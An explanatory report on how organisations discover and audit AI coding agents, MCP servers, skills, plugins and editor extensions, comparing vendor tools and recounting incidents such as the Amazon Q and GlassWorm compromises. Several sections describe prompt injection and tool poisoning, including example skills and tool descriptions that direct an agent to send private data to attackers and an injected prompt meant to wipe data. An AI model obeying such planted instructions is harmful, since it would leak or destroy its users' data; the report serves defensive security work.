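# Security products for AI agents, coding assistants and MCP servers

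## What agents install and how attackers use it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or calling online services. A coding assistant, such as Claude Code, Codex, Copilot or Cursor, is an agent that reads, writes and runs software on a developer's machine. Developers extend these assistants with add-ons, which can be written instructions for a kind of task, connections to a bug tracker or a database, or packages that combine the two. Many add-ons come from public sites where almost anyone can publish, and installing one can take a single command. Security companies sell products that find the agents and add-ons on an organisation's machines, check the add-ons, and block harmful actions.

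### What a coding assistant can reach

A chatbot only produces text, but in a coding assistant, a surrounding program turns some of the model's output into actions on the machine and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which can take dozens of actions for one task. To fix failing tests, for example, the assistant runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again.

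Claude Code can read and change files in the folder where the developer starts it and in that folder's subfolders, and files elsewhere with permission. It can also run any command that the developer could run, without being given a password, because operating systems grant access to user accounts and the assistant runs under the developer's account, like the editor or the terminal. If that account can open the file that holds the login keys for the company's servers, the assistant's commands can open it too. If the laptop is inside the company network, those commands also make their connections from inside it.

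Permission settings only partly limit an agent's access. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer before it edits a file or runs most commands. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic warns that even in manual mode, the boundary around the working folder is only a prompt, so a command the developer approves can still write anywhere the account can. Users or their organisation can turn on a sandbox, which sets a firmer limit enforced by the operating system. Microsoft similarly warns in *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that manual permissions do not produce a prompt for every action, because rules and saved approvals can let calls through. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the edit can be undone, but it cannot reverse a change to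 a remote database.

### Skills, MCP servers, plugins and extensions

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. The Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, requires one file, SKILL.md, with a name, a description and the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Developers can write their own skills or install them from a skill hub, a public site such as ClawHub or skills.sh. One hub, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

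An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for requests and replies that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In July, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. A server can be local or remote, and the difference matters a good deal for security.

The assistant starts a local server as a child process on the same machine and exchanges Model Context Protocol messages with it through standard input and output. The server is a downloaded program, and without a sandbox it runs with the same privileges as the assistant. The configuration line that starts it can also hide a harmful command, so the protocol's security guidance requires assistants with one-click installation to show the exact command and wait for approval. A remote server runs on someone else's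 computer and answers requests over the network, usually from many users. It installs nothing on the developer's laptop, but it receives what the agent sends and can use any account access the developer has granted it. Its operator can also change how it behaves without anyone downloading anything.

Plugins are packages for a coding assistant that can bundle skills, MCP servers and hooks. A hook is a point at which the agent runs an outside check or command before or after an action. An enabled plugin's servers run and its hooks fire in every session, even if the developer never uses the plugin. Anthropic writes, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you." Plugins also make it harder to know which MCP servers are present, because a project's list of servers does not include those that plugins have added.

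Extensions, which predate agents, are add-ons that a code editor or browser runs whether or not an AI model is involved. Browsers limit what extensions can do, but according to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension in that editor has the same permissions as the editor itself, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs.

| Add-on | What it contains | What sets it going | Access it has |
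|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes scripts | The model or the user picks it for a task | The agent's |
| Local MCP server | A program on the developer's machine | The assistant starts it; the model calls its tools | The developer's account, unless a sandbox limits it |
| Remote MCP server | A program on another machine | The model calls its tools over the network | Data the agent sends, and accounts the developer has connected |
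| Plugin | Skills, hooks and MCP servers in one package | The assistant loads it in each session | The developer's account |
| Editor extension | A program | The editor starts it | The editor's, hence the developer's account |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer types "find out why the checkout page is slow, and file a ticket" into Claude Code, which has one skill for measuring web pages and one MCP server for the ticket system. The request would go roughly as follows.

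1. When the session opens, the assistant loads the project's standing instructions in full. It also loads the name and description of each skill and, as Anthropic explains, the names of the available MCP tools.
2. The description of the measuring skill fits the task, so the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file. The instructions there call for a script in the skill's folder, and the agent runs it.
3. The assistant asks the ticket server for its list of tools. The reply gives each tool's name, the inputs it takes, and a tool description, the text that tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. In the design that Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* sets out, the assistant pools the tools of all connected servers into one registry. Claude Code fetches the full definitions only when the model needs them.
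4. The model picks the tool for creating tickets and writes the inputs. The assistant sends the call.
5. The server creates the ticket and returns a confirmation, which the model reads before it decides whether anything remains to be done.

By the end, the model's input contains the developer's request, the skill, the tool description, the script's output and the server's reply. All of it is text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from material it is only meant to work on. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will process it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be in a web page or a bug report as well as in an add-on. When it is in an MCP tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the security company Invariant Labs'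 account of tool poisoning, points out that the model receives these descriptions but the user normally does not see them.

Asking the developer to approve each tool call helps less than it seems to. *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) showed that a malicious server's text can steer the model before the model has called any of that server's tools. The model can then do damage through another tool that the developer trusts and approves by habit. Loading tool definitions on demand reduces the text that reaches the model early, but Claude Code still loads a server's general instructions at the start, so the attack remains possible. Judging each server separately is also not enough. One server may read private files, another may fetch web pages, and a third may send messages; an instruction injected into a web page can make the model use all three together. The Model Context Protocol project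 (2026) described this risk as a property of the session, not of any single server.

### Four routes of attack

The simplest attack is to put malicious code in an add-on. For example, a skill for tidying invoices could include a script that renames the files as promised but also copies the developer's cloud keys to the attacker's server. The attacker only has to deceive the person who installs the skill, not the model. A local MCP server or an editor extension can contain the same code and run it without any action by the model.

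An attacker can make a skill malicious with instructions alone. For example, a skill for writing release notes could end with a step, labelled as a quality check, that tells the agent to send the draft and the customer list to an outside address. The agent can already send files, so the attacker only has to write the instruction. Yang and colleagues distinguish between a code channel and an instruction channel in malicious skills, and one skill can use both. Attackers have used both channels in practice. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in February 2026, they put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub.

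An add-on can also become malicious after a team has approved it. For example, a company might review a remote calendar server and find it harmless. If the owner later sells it, the buyer could rewrite one tool description so that the model includes private meeting notes in its calls. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's tool list change over time. The server should notify any assistant that has subscribed to these changes, but a malicious operator can choose not to send the notice. Servers may also offer different tools to different logins, so a reviewer's account might never receive the list that the developers get.

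The last route is to exploit an accidental flaw in a legitimate add-on. For example, a server that searches a photo archive might pass album names to a system command without checking them. An outsider could then file a bug report containing an album name with a command hidden in it. When the agent reads the report and passes the name to the server, the machine runs the outsider's command.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 24 flaws involving MCP in the public register of software vulnerabilities, disclosed up to February 2026. Insufficient input checking caused 18 of them. Eleven were in servers, eight in the programs that connect to servers and five in developer kits. Three of the critical flaws were in Anthropic's own server for git, the version-control program, so a reputable publisher does not guarantee that a server is free of such flaws. Twenty-one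 of the 24 had a severity rating of high or critical, but that share is a poor guide to how dangerous the average server is, because the sample is small and includes only flaws that someone thought worth reporting.

### Why flaws and malice need different tests

A vulnerable add-on can harm its user because its author made a mistake, while a malicious one is designed to do harm. To find a vulnerability, a tester traces untrusted input through the program and looks for places where it reaches a command, file path or database without a check. To find malice, the tester compares what the add-on does with what it is supposed to do, and looks for concealment. Code analysis alone can't determine whether an add-on is malicious, because the same operation, such as reading a password file, is expected in a password manager but alarming in a weather tool. A team can keep a vulnerable server out of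 use until its author fixes it, but needs to remove a malicious one and find out what it has already taken.

Yang and colleagues classify skills by intent and harm. A skill with malicious intent is malicious, even if its attack cannot do damage. A skill with legitimate intent is risky if its behaviour could cause harm and benign otherwise. If reviewers cannot establish intent, for example because part of the text is hidden without explanation, they classify the skill as suspicious. The team applied this scheme by hand to 157 skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious, and confirmed only 95 as malicious. The rest belonged in other categories. In the team's tests, automated detectors also wrongly reported vulnerabilities, gaps in documentation and breaches of safety policy as malicious.

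Scanners inspect an add-on and report signs of malice or weakness, and a scanner built to find one can do very badly at finding the other. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal, which runs files past dozens of antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the hub's review had judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive authority, flagged 14. It flagged about three quarters of the 25,504 skills that the review had judged only suspicious. The review was itself automated, and one of its inputs was SkillSpector's results, so these figures cannot establish which scanner is more accurate. They do suggest that the two look for different things, and that either one can clear a skill without checking for many possible problems.

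### What the products do, and how to score them

The products do up to four jobs. They find the agents and add-ons in an organisation, including shadow agents, which staff use without the security team's knowledge or approval. They audit add-ons with scanners. They restrict the source by allowing only approved add-ons and by pinning, which fixes an add-on to one reviewed version. They also monitor agents at work and block harmful actions, using hooks or an MCP gateway, a service between agents and MCP servers. Stopping an attack usually takes more than one of these jobs. An audit in March could not have caught the calendar server's change in June, and pinning a local program does not prevent changes to a remote one.

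Independent tests of scanners rely on three measures, which a small example can define. In this example, a scanner checks ten skills, four malicious and six harmless. It flags three of the malicious skills and two of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.
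- Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious: 3 of 5, or 60%.

Recall means little by itself, since a scanner that flags everything scores 100%. Precision depends on how common malicious items are in the collection. The scanner in the example looks tolerable because four of the ten skills it scanned are malicious. The automated review on ClawHub judged 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, about three in a thousand. If those 206 were malicious and the rest harmless, the same scanner, with the same recall and false positive rate, would flag about 155 malicious skills and 22,400 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 60% to less than 1%.

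## Finding the agents and add-ons in an organisation

Most of these products begin with discovery, which means finding and recording the agents and add-ons in an organisation, because nobody can check an add-on they don't know about. Companies already keep registers of their laptops, software and online accounts, but these leave out much of what matters about agents. Sullivan, in *How do you discover agents that aren't in the inventory?*, gives the example of a laptop with Cursor on it. The company's device-management software will list Cursor as an installed program, but not the MCP server that the developer added to Cursor with a few lines in a settings file, or the personal access token that server uses to reach the company's code.

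Whether an agent is a shadow agent depends on what the security team knows about and has approved, so Claude Code can be approved in one company and a shadow agent in another. A discovery tool can only detect that an agent is present. For example, Microsoft's "Shadow AI" page for administrators can detect seven named agents, including ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop, both of which a company may well have approved (Microsoft, 2026).

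The discovery methods are easiest to compare on one machine. Suppose a developer's laptop has these five items on it:

- Claude Code, which the company approved and pays for
- Cursor, which the developer uses with a personal account
- a local MCP server that queries a test database, which Claude Code starts
- a remote MCP server for design files, to which Cursor connects
- a copy of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, with the program renamed "notes" and its settings moved to an unusual folder

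The security team has approved only the first.

### Configuration files

Assistants keep their settings in files at known places on the disk, and these files list the MCP servers that each assistant should start or connect to. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a tool that device-management software runs on a schedule to read these files. For each assistant it supports, the tool parses the files on the laptop and uploads a list of the assistants and their MCP servers. It also records whether each assistant has GitGuardian's hooks and which email address its subscription uses. On the example laptop, that address would show that Cursor runs on a personal account. An optional setting rebuilds past MCP calls from the transcripts that assistants keep, which helps investigators find out what happened before anyone installed monitoring.

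Names don't reliably identify MCP servers, because each developer can give the same server a different name. In *Going Deeper*, the blogger Trent (2026) recommends identifying a remote server by its address and a local one by the command that starts it, together with its package or path.

The method only works for assistants that keep their files in locations the tool checks. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* lists what one commercial product can find for 14 agents. For Claude Code and Cursor, the product finds both MCP servers and skills on macOS, Linux and Windows. For OpenClaw it finds skills but no MCP servers, for Amazon Q it finds MCP servers but no skills, and for OpenCode it finds neither. The method would completely miss the renamed agent on the example laptop, because its settings are not in a location any tool would check.

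A settings file also gives a server's address or start command but not the tools the server offers. Snyk contacts remote servers to get a list of their tools. It does not start local servers, and instead looks them up in a catalogue of servers it has already assessed. If a remote server needs a login the scanner doesn't have, or a local server is missing from the catalogue, the server's record has the status "Discovery only" and no risk assessment. The database server on the example laptop might well get this status if someone at the company wrote it.

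### Endpoint records

Many companies already run security software on their laptops and desktops (endpoints) that tracks programs, processes and files. Several vendors have extended this software to recognise agents. Microsoft Defender supports command-line assistants, desktop applications, code editors, editor extensions and several agents related to OpenClaw. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) reports that it supports more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. The feature left preview in October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026).

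Defender counts an agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders appears once, as Microsoft explains. The Microsoft documentation gives these fields for each agent:

- name, version and related process
- device and user
- dates of first sighting and last update
- integrity level (the privileges with which Windows runs the process), a trust indicator, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically
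- configured MCP servers, if Defender detects any

Defender also maps each agent to the cloud resources its user can reach. In one of Shteinberg's examples, a ChatGPT Desktop agent has no cloud permissions of its own but is tied to an Amazon account that can access storage and an encryption key.

Other products record a wider range of traces. DefenseClaw, which Cisco's *AI Discovery* documents, sorts what it finds into 15 categories, including running processes, editor extensions, MCP servers, skills, plugins, software packages, and lookups of model providers' internet addresses. Its continuous scanner marks each trace as new, changed or gone and gives it a confidence score. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* describes an inventory that shows which agents can load each skill, where the skill came from and whether it contains anything executable.

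Endpoint software would probably find both assistants on the example laptop, and the local server through Claude Code's settings. The renamed agent would be harder to find. DefenseClaw's quick scan checks known locations for programs and settings files, so it would miss a copy for which both locations have changed. The continuous scanner might still detect a lookup of a model provider's address, or a variable whose name suggests a provider's access key. That would show that something on the laptop uses an AI model, but not what it is. A company can add its own signatures for agents that the standard set does not cover, but only once it knows about them. The result for Defender is hard to predict because Microsoft's overview names the supported agents but not the signs by which the product recognises them.

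Endpoint inventories can also list software that is no longer installed. DefenseClaw's quick scan reports an assistant as installed if it finds either a settings file or a working program, so it may still report an assistant that someone has removed if a folder is left behind. The scan runs a program to check its version only if the program is in a trusted folder, since running an unknown file could do harm.

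### Hooks inside a session

For discovery, hooks only need to report actions, though they can also block them. A hook starts a program that receives a description of each event, such as a call to an MCP tool, and writes it to a log. Other software sends the log to a central database. The security team can then list every server that agents have called and who used each one.

The security and search company Elastic logged what Cursor did on its own staff's machines. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that approves every action immediately and then records it. Each record has fields for the time, user, email address, machine, model, session, tool, command, file path and MCP server. In the first two months the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 people. Elastic had previously listed only the MCP servers that people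 remembered to mention. It found more than 300 in the logs, and 86% of them had only one or two users each.

A hook records nothing until an event triggers it. If the developer in the example adds the design-files server on Monday but does not use it until Friday, the call log will not show it for four days. Hooks also cover only the assistants in which someone has installed them, so they miss the renamed agent too. Elastic sent its hook to some machines through Cursor's management console, which reaches only company accounts, so a developer with a personal account would not receive it that way. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine, but no data arrived until people restarted the program. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hook, though an active machine that has stopped sending events is a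 warning sign.

### Network traffic

A company can also look for agents in the traffic that leaves its laptops. The simplest method uses lookups of internet addresses, which show that a laptop has contacted a particular AI service but not what it did there. CrowdStrike (2026) uses these lookups to find AI services that its other methods miss. A more detailed method routes the traffic through a checkpoint that decrypts it and can recognise MCP messages by their format, even if the server is private and not in any catalogue. Trent reports that Microsoft's Global Secure Access had this ability in preview in August 2026. The feature needs software on the laptop, the right forwarding rules and permission to decrypt traffic. When Global Secure Access is on, Microsoft's Shadow AI page also shows how many domains an agent contacted, how many requests it made and how much data it sent and received.

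On the example laptop, this method would find the design-files server but not the database server, because the messages between the database server and Claude Code never leave the machine. If the database server connects to the internet itself, the company may notice those connections, but they will not look like MCP traffic. The renamed agent would leave traces if it uses an online model, though they might be hard to distinguish from Claude Code's if both use the same provider.

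An MCP gateway produces better records because it handles each session and tool call directly and can keep track of when each server was last used. But it only records traffic that people send through it. According to Sullivan, a gateway discovers approved agents, and other methods have to find the rest.

### Connectors to cloud services and identity systems

Staff build some agents inside business software, for example to answer customers' questions. These agents run on the software provider's computers rather than on laptops. To find them, an administrator gives the discovery product access to the platform's management interface, and the product requests a list of agents. CrowdStrike's product connects to Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI Enterprise GPT and Nexos.ai, and records each agent's configuration, tools, data sources and owner in one format. Microsoft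 lists cloud agents in the same inventory as the local agents that Defender finds, and has extended that inventory to agents on platforms from Amazon, Google and Anthropic.

Cloud providers can also list the servers that a company runs itself. InfoQ's *Amazon API Gateway Adds API Portal to Discover APIs and AI Endpoints* (2026) reports that Amazon's new portal lists the programming interfaces behind three of its services and flags any that are MCP servers. Identity systems, which let staff log in to many services with one account, also record who has signed in to which AI product. These records do not show what agents those users run or what the agents can reach.

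Connectors work only for platforms that the company already knows it uses. For the example laptop, they might show that the developer signed in to Claude with a company account, but nothing about the other four items.

### Scans of the open internet

Internet scans look for MCP servers without access to any company's machines. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of web certificates, package registries, MCP directories, and search engines that index internet-connected machines. Padilla's software sent each address the protocol's opening message and confirmed the server if it gave a valid reply. Four runs in July 2026, each with up to 4,110 addresses, confirmed 640 different servers.

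A search on one of those engines, Censys, had returned about 21,000 results in May. Padilla did not confirm these individually, and treats 640 as a lower bound. Servers that replied with a login error remained unconfirmed candidates, so the confirmed count is skewed towards servers that don't require a login. The count also changes quickly. Of 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this mostly to short-lived test deployments, although some of the servers may only have been temporarily unavailable.

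A company could use the same method to look for servers that its own staff have put online by mistake. The method would reveal very little about the example laptop. It might find the design-files server, if that server responds to requests from outsiders, but would not link it to the developer. It cannot reach local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority of all MCP servers.

The table shows what each method would find on the laptop, according to the vendors' documentation and assuming the company has installed each tool correctly.

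| Method | Claude Code | Cursor, personal account | Local server | Remote server | Renamed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Endpoint records | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Claude Code's settings | Yes, through Cursor's settings | Perhaps a trace |
| Hooks | Yes | Depends on how the hook reaches it | Once the agent calls it | Once the agent calls it, if Cursor has the hook | No |
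| Network traffic | Traffic to the AI service | Traffic to the AI service | No | Yes, with decryption | Perhaps unexplained traffic |
| Cloud and identity connectors | Sign-in only | No | No | No | No |
| Internet scan | No | No | No | Perhaps, without a link to the laptop | No |

### Configuration files or run time

Vendors disagree about where to look first. Nightfall's *You Can't Secure AI Agents You Haven't Found* argues for configuration files, on the grounds that gateways and network tools miss any server a developer has configured directly. Nightfall's software reads the configuration files of every code editor on every managed device, which the company says gives "a complete picture of what's been set up". Obsidian Security's *MCP Server Discovery* (2026) argues that "shadow MCP servers only reveal themselves at runtime" and that an inventory built from configuration files will always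 be incomplete.

Obsidian's claim is wrong for the example laptop. Nobody approved the database server, but Claude Code cannot start it without an entry in its settings, so a tool that reads those settings will find it. A shadow server is by definition missing from the list of approved servers, but it usually has to appear in the assistant's own settings. The article treats both sources as if they omitted shadow servers. Waiting for run time can also delay discovery, since the developer added the design-files server on Monday but first used it on Friday.

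Nightfall's claim doesn't hold for the renamed agent, because any MCP servers it uses are listed in a file that the tool isn't set up to read. Other connections may not be listed in a local file. Snyk, for example, only finds the connectors that people add to Claude if they use them through Claude Code.

Two of Obsidian's other arguments are stronger. First, a settings file does not show which tools a server currently offers, so someone has to query the server or monitor it in use. Second, much of the article is about agents on business platforms such as Copilot Studio, where an agent may use the credentials of the person who built it and call other agents that have their own connections, and no file on a laptop would record any of this.

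For coding assistants, then, configuration files are the better source for what an agent could use, and run-time records for what it did use. The products have partly converged on using both. Nightfall also counts calls to local servers and measures how much data remote ones transfer, and GitGuardian's inventory can include past calls. Neither approach solves the problem of an agent that the tool does not recognise. The most useful evidence of such an agent on the example laptop is an unexplained connection to a model provider, which somebody then has to investigate.

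### How common agents and add-ons are

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell discovery tools. In June, Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reported that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding tools, 37% ran three or more, and 50.8% had at least one MCP server. Of those with MCP servers, one in seven (about 7% of all developers in the sample) had at least one security finding, and one in 12 (about 4% of all developers) had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. A separate analysis of early customers found that 22.8% of developers had at least one skill. Elsewhere, Snyk counts 4,524 different MCP servers in the scan data.

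The figures for installed tools are probably more reliable than those for risk, because installed tools and servers are listed in the settings, while risk findings depend on the criteria in Snyk's own scanner. Under Snyk's current scoring, a server can get a high score because its tools retrieve private data or make destructive changes, even if they are designed to do so. The sample consists of environments that Snyk's software had scanned, so it is not a random selection of developers. Snyk (2026) announced its discovery and enforcement product, Evo Agentic Development Security, on the same day as the report, 23 June, and put it on sale six days later. At the launch, Snyk's technology chief said that most organisations have no complete inventory of their agents, MCP servers and skills. That is plausible, but the scan data cannot confirm it because they cover what is on the machines, not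 what the security teams knew.

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's statement that one Fortune 500 customer found 18,000 agents on its machines after approving only 300. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow agents. The comparison also depends on what each number counts. If CrowdStrike counts agents as Microsoft does, 6,000 developers with three assistants each would produce 18,000 agents, and if the 300 approvals were for kinds of agent or for teams, the two numbers would not be comparable. CrowdStrike also puts the average at about 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify.

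Elastic's count of more than 300 MCP servers is narrower but easier to interpret, because it covers one company, one assistant and only servers that agents called. Sullivan cites a survey in which 92% of 235 security and technology chiefs at large companies said they lacked full visibility into their agents' identities. The survey measures how confident they are in their records, but not how many agents are missing from them.

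### How complete an inventory is

No independent test appears to have measured how complete any of these inventories is. The documentation from Microsoft, GitGuardian, Cisco and Snyk lists what the products support but gives no recall figure (the share of the agents and add-ons present that a product finds). A simple test would be to set up some machines with a known collection of agents and add-ons, including renamed and newly released agents, then run each product and count what it finds. The example laptop is a very small version of this test, but its results come from reading documentation rather than running the products.

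The nearest public evidence is a case Trent describes, in which one of his readers found 122 MCP connections on one Microsoft administration page and 5 MCP servers on two others. Both numbers could be right. The first page lists connectors available for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft switches many of them on by default, and hardly anyone may be using them. The other two pages list servers that Defender has detected and classified. None of the pages is a full list of the servers that the company's agents can reach, and Trent advises combining all the sources instead of waiting for their numbers to match.

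Companies can roughly estimate what they have missed by comparing two discovery methods. Elastic suggests checking which machines have the assistant installed but send no hook events. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate animal populations, and it works for servers too. Suppose a company finds 80 servers in a department through configuration files and 50 through hooks, with 40 on both lists. The hooks found half of the servers listed in the configuration files. If they also found half of all the servers, the department has about 100, of which the two lists together contain 90. The estimate is only good if the methods miss different things. Both methods miss a renamed agent, so the real total is likely to be higher.

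### What discovery reveals about staff

The methods that find the most agents and add-ons also collect the most information about how people work. GitGuardian reads settings files on the laptop without uploading them, and reports any password or key it finds only as a hash, from which nobody can directly read the original. This matters because settings files often contain credentials, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025. Its records do include the email address of a personal subscription and, if the option to rebuild past calls is turned on, what the agent sent to each tool. A separate experimental option uploads raw activity records for GitGuardian to scan.

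DefenseClaw records the names of variables but not their values, and replaces full file paths with hashes. It can also search a developer's command history for AI programs and watch address lookups. Administrators can turn these functions on or off separately, and Cisco advises them to consult their privacy team before using the broader ones. Decrypting network traffic is more intrusive, since the checkpoint can then read whatever passes through it.

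Elastic's script doesn't keep prompts, model responses or file contents, but it keeps the text of every command, which can contain a password. Elastic limited access to the small team that runs the system. Before installing the script across the company, it also published an internal page explaining what the script collects and who can see it. Elastic reports that staff did not object to the basic idea, although this is the employer's account. In March 2026, CrowdStrike announced a feature for desktop AI applications that would show security teams the full text of employees' prompts, which is more than a company needs if it only wants to know which agents it has.

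### From a record to an owner

An inventory becomes useful once somebody is responsible for each entry. Entries usually include an account name, which is a good start for an assistant on one person's laptop but can still point to the wrong person. One of Microsoft's Defender searches lists every user with credentials on the device where an agent runs, which on a shared machine could include several colleagues and a support technician. Finding the responsible person is even harder for remote servers, because whoever first connected one may have no say in how it works or who else uses it.

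CrowdStrike has automated part of this step. Columbus describes a demonstration in which CrowdStrike's software found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with the identity system of the engineer's company without anyone filling in a form. The company can then track the agent, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow it. Sullivan's options are to approve the agent and move it to a monitored route, reduce its access, or revoke it. Obsidian adds that security teams, IT departments and business units often disagree about who should decide.

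The number of small decisions is itself a problem. At Elastic, at least 250 of the MCP servers had only one or two users. A security team that wanted a named owner and a decision for each would have to talk to a lot of people, and developers can add new servers in less than a minute.

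## Auditing editor extensions and agent plugins

Once a company knows which add-ons it has, it must work out which are safe. Editor extensions are the oldest kind, and the sites that distribute them already check what they publish. The less thorough those checks are, the more the company's own auditor has to do.

### Permissions, updates and marketplace checks

Extensions in Visual Studio Code (VS Code) have the same permissions as the editor, so users cannot restrict one to a single project folder, for example. According to Visual Studio Code, the first time a user installs an extension from an outside publisher, the editor asks whether to trust that publisher. It doesn't ask again for later versions, which it installs automatically by default, so a developer who once approved a colour theme has in effect approved its future updates and anything else the publisher releases.

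Microsoft runs the Visual Studio Marketplace, the main source of extensions. According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), several antivirus engines scan each package, and a match blocks publication. The Marketplace scans the package again soon after publication, because the engines can lag behind new malware, and periodically rescans its whole collection. It also runs each package in a sandbox to observe its behaviour. Security engineers review anything that the rescans or the sandbox flag. If they remove a malicious extension, VS Code uninstalls it from users' machines, but this can't recover a password the extension has already sent to an attacker.

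Between January and early June 2025, Microsoft reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110 of them, or about four in five. These figures don't show what share of all malicious extensions the Marketplace catches, because nobody knows how many were never reviewed.

The Marketplace also signs each extension, and VS Code checks the signature at installation. A valid signature shows that the package is the one the Marketplace published, but a malicious package that passed the scans would also have one.

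Several editors built on VS Code's code, including Cursor, get their extensions from Open VSX, an open-source registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. After an attack, the foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* announced several improvements, including automated scanning of extensions when they are published. Its *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* describes a broader set of checks that would detect impersonated names, exposed passwords and known malicious patterns. The registry would also hold suspicious uploads for review instead of publishing them immediately.

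### An extension audit in order

Suppose a company is deciding whether to allow an extension that tidies up data files.

The auditor starts with the publisher. A blue check mark on the Marketplace means that the publisher has proved ownership of a web domain and has been in good standing for at least six months, but it does not guarantee that the code is safe. The auditor also checks that the extension's link to a public code repository is genuine, since impostors can copy a popular extension's link and logo. A recent change of owner matters because the new owner can send updates to existing users. Download counts are weak evidence, since attackers can inflate them with bots.

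The auditor next checks what access the extension requests. A browser extension has to declare its permissions in a manifest. A VS Code extension's manifest, package.json, does not limit its access, but it lists the events that start the extension. A file tidier should start when someone opens a data file, so the auditor would question one that starts with the editor. The manifest can also name other extensions to install alongside this one. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) reported that VS Code installed these without asking the user. The editor's newer trust prompt only partly solves this, because trusting one publisher also means trusting the publishers of every extension installed this way, so the auditor has to examine each of those extensions too.

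The third step is to inspect the code in the package that users download, because it may differ from the code in the public repository. Automated tools can search the package for places where the extension starts other programs, loads more code or contacts an outside address. They can also find passwords left in the files and bundled libraries with known flaws. Some publishers scramble their code to make it hard to copy, and Microsoft warns them that this can cause false alarms and slow review.

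The auditor then runs the extension on a disposable machine with fake credentials and records its network traffic. An extension that tidies files, for example, should have little reason to make network connections. This test can miss malware that waits a week before acting or acts only when it finds a real company's files.

Finally, the auditor compares each new version with the last one. If version 2.4 of the file tidier starts a command-line program and version 2.3 did not, someone should find out why. Comparing scrambled code line by line turns up many irrelevant differences, so it helps to compare behavior, such as which programs each version starts and which addresses it contacts. This has to happen before an update reaches the developers' machines, so the company must first turn off the editor's automatic extension updates.

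### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as a VS Code extension. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, it had nearly one million installs when an outsider added malicious code to its public repository on 13 July 2025. The code contained a prompt intended to wipe data.

The attacker used an access token from the extension's automated build system. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had overly broad permissions, which allowed the attacker to commit code to the repository. The next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code.

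After security researchers reported the change, AWS published a bulletin on 23 July, at most ten days after the altered version became available. The first version of the bulletin described an "attempted" modification that had not affected end users. Two days later, AWS updated it to say that the malicious code did go out with the extension, but that a syntax error prevented it from working. According to the vulnerability record, reproduced in RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, the code ran whenever the extension started, but the error stopped it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line program.

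AWS revoked the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The bulletin does not include a count of the machines that received the altered version, and the figure of one million covers all installs of the extension. None of the checks stopped the release, and users escaped harm because the attacker made a coding mistake.

### GlassWorm, October 2025

GlassWorm is malware that steals developers' credentials and gives attackers remote control of their machines. Koi Security announced it in October 2025 and described it as the first worm to target VS Code extensions. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that it compromised seven extensions on Open VSX on 17 October, with more than 10,700 downloads. Koi Security found the malware when its risk engine detected abnormal behaviour in one of the extensions, CodeJoy.

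CodeJoy was already a popular extension when attackers added malware in version 1.8.3, according to Techzine. They wrote the malicious code in Unicode characters that code editors don't display, so a person reading the file would see only blank space. The malware received instructions through a blockchain, which is hard to shut down, and used Google Calendar as a backup.

The Eclipse Foundation disputes part of this account. It confirms that the attackers published malicious extensions using access tokens that developers had accidentally exposed in public repositories. But it objects to the word "worm", because the malware stole credentials that the attackers could use to extend their access but did not spread by itself. The foundation also believes that bots and the attackers' own promotional tricks inflated the reported total of 35,800 downloads.

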